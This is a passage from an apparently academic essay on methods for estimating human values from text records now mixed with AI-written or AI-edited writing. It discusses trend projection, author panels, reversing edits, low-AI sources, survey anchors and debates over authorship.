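An archive of pre-AI text can't show what people think now. A researcher can extend the trend in that text to the present, as Holzwarth and colleagues do for marker words, and treat the result as what the value score would have been without AI. This assumes that the old trend would have continued. Lee states that assumption for word counts and therefore calls the resulting figures "conditional" lower bounds.

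It is harder to assume that an earlier trend would have continued for values than for words like "these". Wheeler and colleagues found that general moral words in books fell until about 1980 and then rose. Someone projecting the 1970s trend forward would have predicted a further fall, and might have attributed the difference to a new technology. A war or a pandemic can also change the trend. Testing the projection on earlier periods shows how often it fails, but not whether it fails for the years since 2022.

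#### The same authors over time

Following the same authors over time removes many of the differences between people who use AI and people who don't. Suppose measured support for a value rises from 40% to 47% in texts by authors who start using AI, and from 40% to 42% in texts by authors who don't. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, two of the seven points are ordinary change and the other five are associated with AI use.

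The assumption fails if people start using AI at the same time as something else changes in their lives. Someone who becomes a manager, for example, may start writing with a model and also start to care more about authority. The comparison also can't distinguish a change in people's values from a change in only their writing. A panel could do this if its members wrote one text a year without AI, on the same topics as their other posts. That text would show the values they now hold, provided they really wrote it alone.

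But writing that researchers supervise is no longer the natural behaviour that makes trace data valuable, an objection Milička raises to all text written under controlled conditions. A fixed panel also misses value change that happens because young people replace old ones. And it can't be used to measure what the score would have been without AI, since even authors who never use a model read what others write with one.

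#### Reversing the edits

If researchers know what an editing tool does to a text, they can try to undo it. Tsirtsis and colleagues have the necessary kind of data, because they scored human posts before and after AI editing. To estimate the effect for any original score, they average the edited scores of posts with similar originals. They use the result to simulate editing in a network, but in principle someone could run it backwards. With the simple editing equation, the original opinion is

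x = (y − (1 − m)ν)/m

where y is the score of the edited text. If edited posts average 44%, m is 0.8 and ν is 60%, the originals averaged 40%. Someone who believed that m was 0.9 would get 42.2%. With the 1.18 that fits Röttger and colleagues' political paragraphs and a midpoint of 50%, the answer would be 44.9%. The correction therefore has to come from the same kind of text, tool and topic as the record.

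The method also assumes that people publish what the tool gives them. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the effect on posts that their classifiers had labelled correctly, and left out edits that switched sides. Real users may publish some of those edits without reading them closely, and discard some that the measurement included. As m approaches zero, the edited text contains hardly any trace of the author's opinion, leaving little to recover.

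Where the reversal works, it gives the values people now hold, not those they would hold without AI.

#### Sources with little AI text

A researcher can also use sources where the AI share is low. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share at about 6% for .edu and .gov pages in August 2026, compared with 29.5% for .com pages. If AI texts score 20 points higher than human ones on average, failing to separate the two would overstate the human average by about 1.2 points for .edu and .gov pages and almost 6 points for .com pages.

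The share isn't stable, however. In early 2024 it was 2.1% for .edu pages and 2.5% for .gov pages. A bigger problem is that a government website describes policy in the voice of an institution, so its page on family benefits isn't evidence of how citizens feel about families. The design works only if the values of writers in the low-AI source change in the same way as those of the population of interest. That is more plausible for a source such as a forum whose members dislike AI, but they may also dislike other new things.

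#### Speech and surveys as anchors

An anchor is a second record, less exposed to AI writing, that a researcher compares with the text series. Suppose support for some value rose by one point a year in both in-person interviews and online posts until 2022. If it has since risen by three points a year in the posts but still by one in the interviews, the extra two points a year probably reflect a change in the text and not in people's values.

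This works only if the two records would have kept moving together without AI. The link between them can be weak even then. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina found very low correlations between organisations' texts and questionnaire answers, and all the texts date from February 2020 to April 2021, before ChatGPT. One possible reason is that the language model scored how prominently a text expressed a concern, while the questionnaire measured how strong the concern was.

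Checking text against an anchor such as a survey may still work for a whole population, as Ahnert and colleagues' comparison of British tweets and surveys suggests. But a researcher would have to show that the text and the anchor moved together before 2022 for the value in question. If they didn't, a gap between them after 2022 means little. The anchor also has to stay free of AI-generated answers, which is no longer safe to assume for online surveys.

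A clean anchor, such as interviews, measures the values people now hold, including any they adopted from AI. If AI has changed people's values as much as it has changed the values expressed in texts, the interviews and the posts will shift by the same amount, and comparing them will show no effect.

### Estimating values without AI

To learn what people would believe without AI, researchers need a group of people whom AI hasn't influenced, or a model of how the influence works. Randomised experiments provide such a group for short periods. Jakesch and colleagues, for example, compared people who had written with a biased assistant to people who had written alone. A control group asked to avoid AI for five years would still talk to friends who use chatbots, and anyone willing to join would be unusual.

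Differences in when people get access to AI tools might help. If a platform introduces an AI writing tool in one country a year before another, researchers can compare how survey answers change in the two. This assumes that opinions in the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel, and that few people read text from the other country. The estimate would cover only that tool, not AI as a whole.

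The alternative is to calculate the answer. In the uniform version of the network model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, each person's opinion settles at a blend of their innate opinion, with weight λ, and the opinion in the posts they read. Solving for the innate opinion gives

innate opinion = (opinion held − (1 − λ) × opinion in posts)/λ

With the figures from the example and λ = 0.3, this returns the correct 0.50. If the researcher assumes λ is 0.4, the result is 0.52, and if they assume 0.2, it is 0.46. The estimate of AI's effect on opinion then ranges from 0.04 to 0.10, when the true effect is 0.057. These calculations also require exact knowledge of both the posts and the opinions behind them, which no study of a real platform has.

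Human value change is even harder to isolate in real networks. In the general version of the model, AI can raise one person's opinion and lower another's on the same topic, depending on whether their contacts' opinions lie below or above the AI system's neutral point. A single correction for the whole population would then be wrong for most people.

### What counts as human expression

Researchers disagree about how to treat the mixed record. One position is that only dated or controlled text can be trusted. An advantage of this rule is that anyone can check a date, whereas an estimate of the AI share depends on a detector or a word list. Milička argues that we have no reliable way to detect AI assistance in an individual text, but also points out that old texts can't answer questions about how people write today. Researchers who followed the rule strictly would have to stop using trace data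 to study values after 2022.

Another position is that researchers can model the contamination instead of avoiding it. Visokay and colleagues do this for the share of text written by AI, correcting for detectors' false positives and misses. The dissertation *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* similarly estimates the AI share of a collection from reference texts of known origin. Neither method requires knowing who wrote any particular text.

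This is reasonable for collections, since errors in individual cases can average out if we know their rates, but it doesn't justify judging individuals. Visokay and colleagues mention the Caine Prize for African Writing. In October 2026, days after the award, its organisers put the winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a detector flagged nearly all of it. The story's writer denies using AI.

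The modelling position's error margins are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, as the narrow interval for the web's AI share showed. A model of human values would need those assumptions and several more about A, the editing and the people who choose to use AI.

Others would say that a text belongs to the writer who approved it, whoever chose the words. People generally take a minister's speech to express the minister's values, even if a speechwriter wrote it. Milička calls the idea of one author per text "illusory" for most published writing, because editors have always intervened. Milička, who isn't a native speaker of English, also had help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in writing the paper, and judged the result more persuasive than an unaided version could have been.

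This position makes the correction unnecessary for edited and approved texts, because their measured score already reflects human expression. It is convincing where people read the text and could easily have changed it, but much less so for a shop owner who posts twenty replies without reading them.

Many cases lie in between. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a participant who gave the model a draft on money and happiness, accepted suggested edits and asked whether the essay was "good to go". The draft said that the answer might depend on other factors, and the writer arrived at the view that money doesn't directly cause happiness but may be necessary for it. The writer's approval doesn't show whether the model helped them find the right words or supplied the conclusion.

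Approval also doesn't make AI-assisted texts comparable with the unaided texts of earlier years. A survey has the same problem when its organisers reword a question, even if every answer is sincere.

How much this matters depends on how the researcher will use the result. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) uses social media posts to find out what harms people attribute to AI, and acknowledges that platforms contain more and more AI-generated content. It treats the posts as possible early warnings to investigate by other methods, rather than as direct reflections of reality. For that purpose, a post that a model reworded can be as useful as one that a person wrote alone, since a false alarm leads only to some extra checking. A claim that a society has become four points more tolerant since 2022 needs a record with much less AI-written text.
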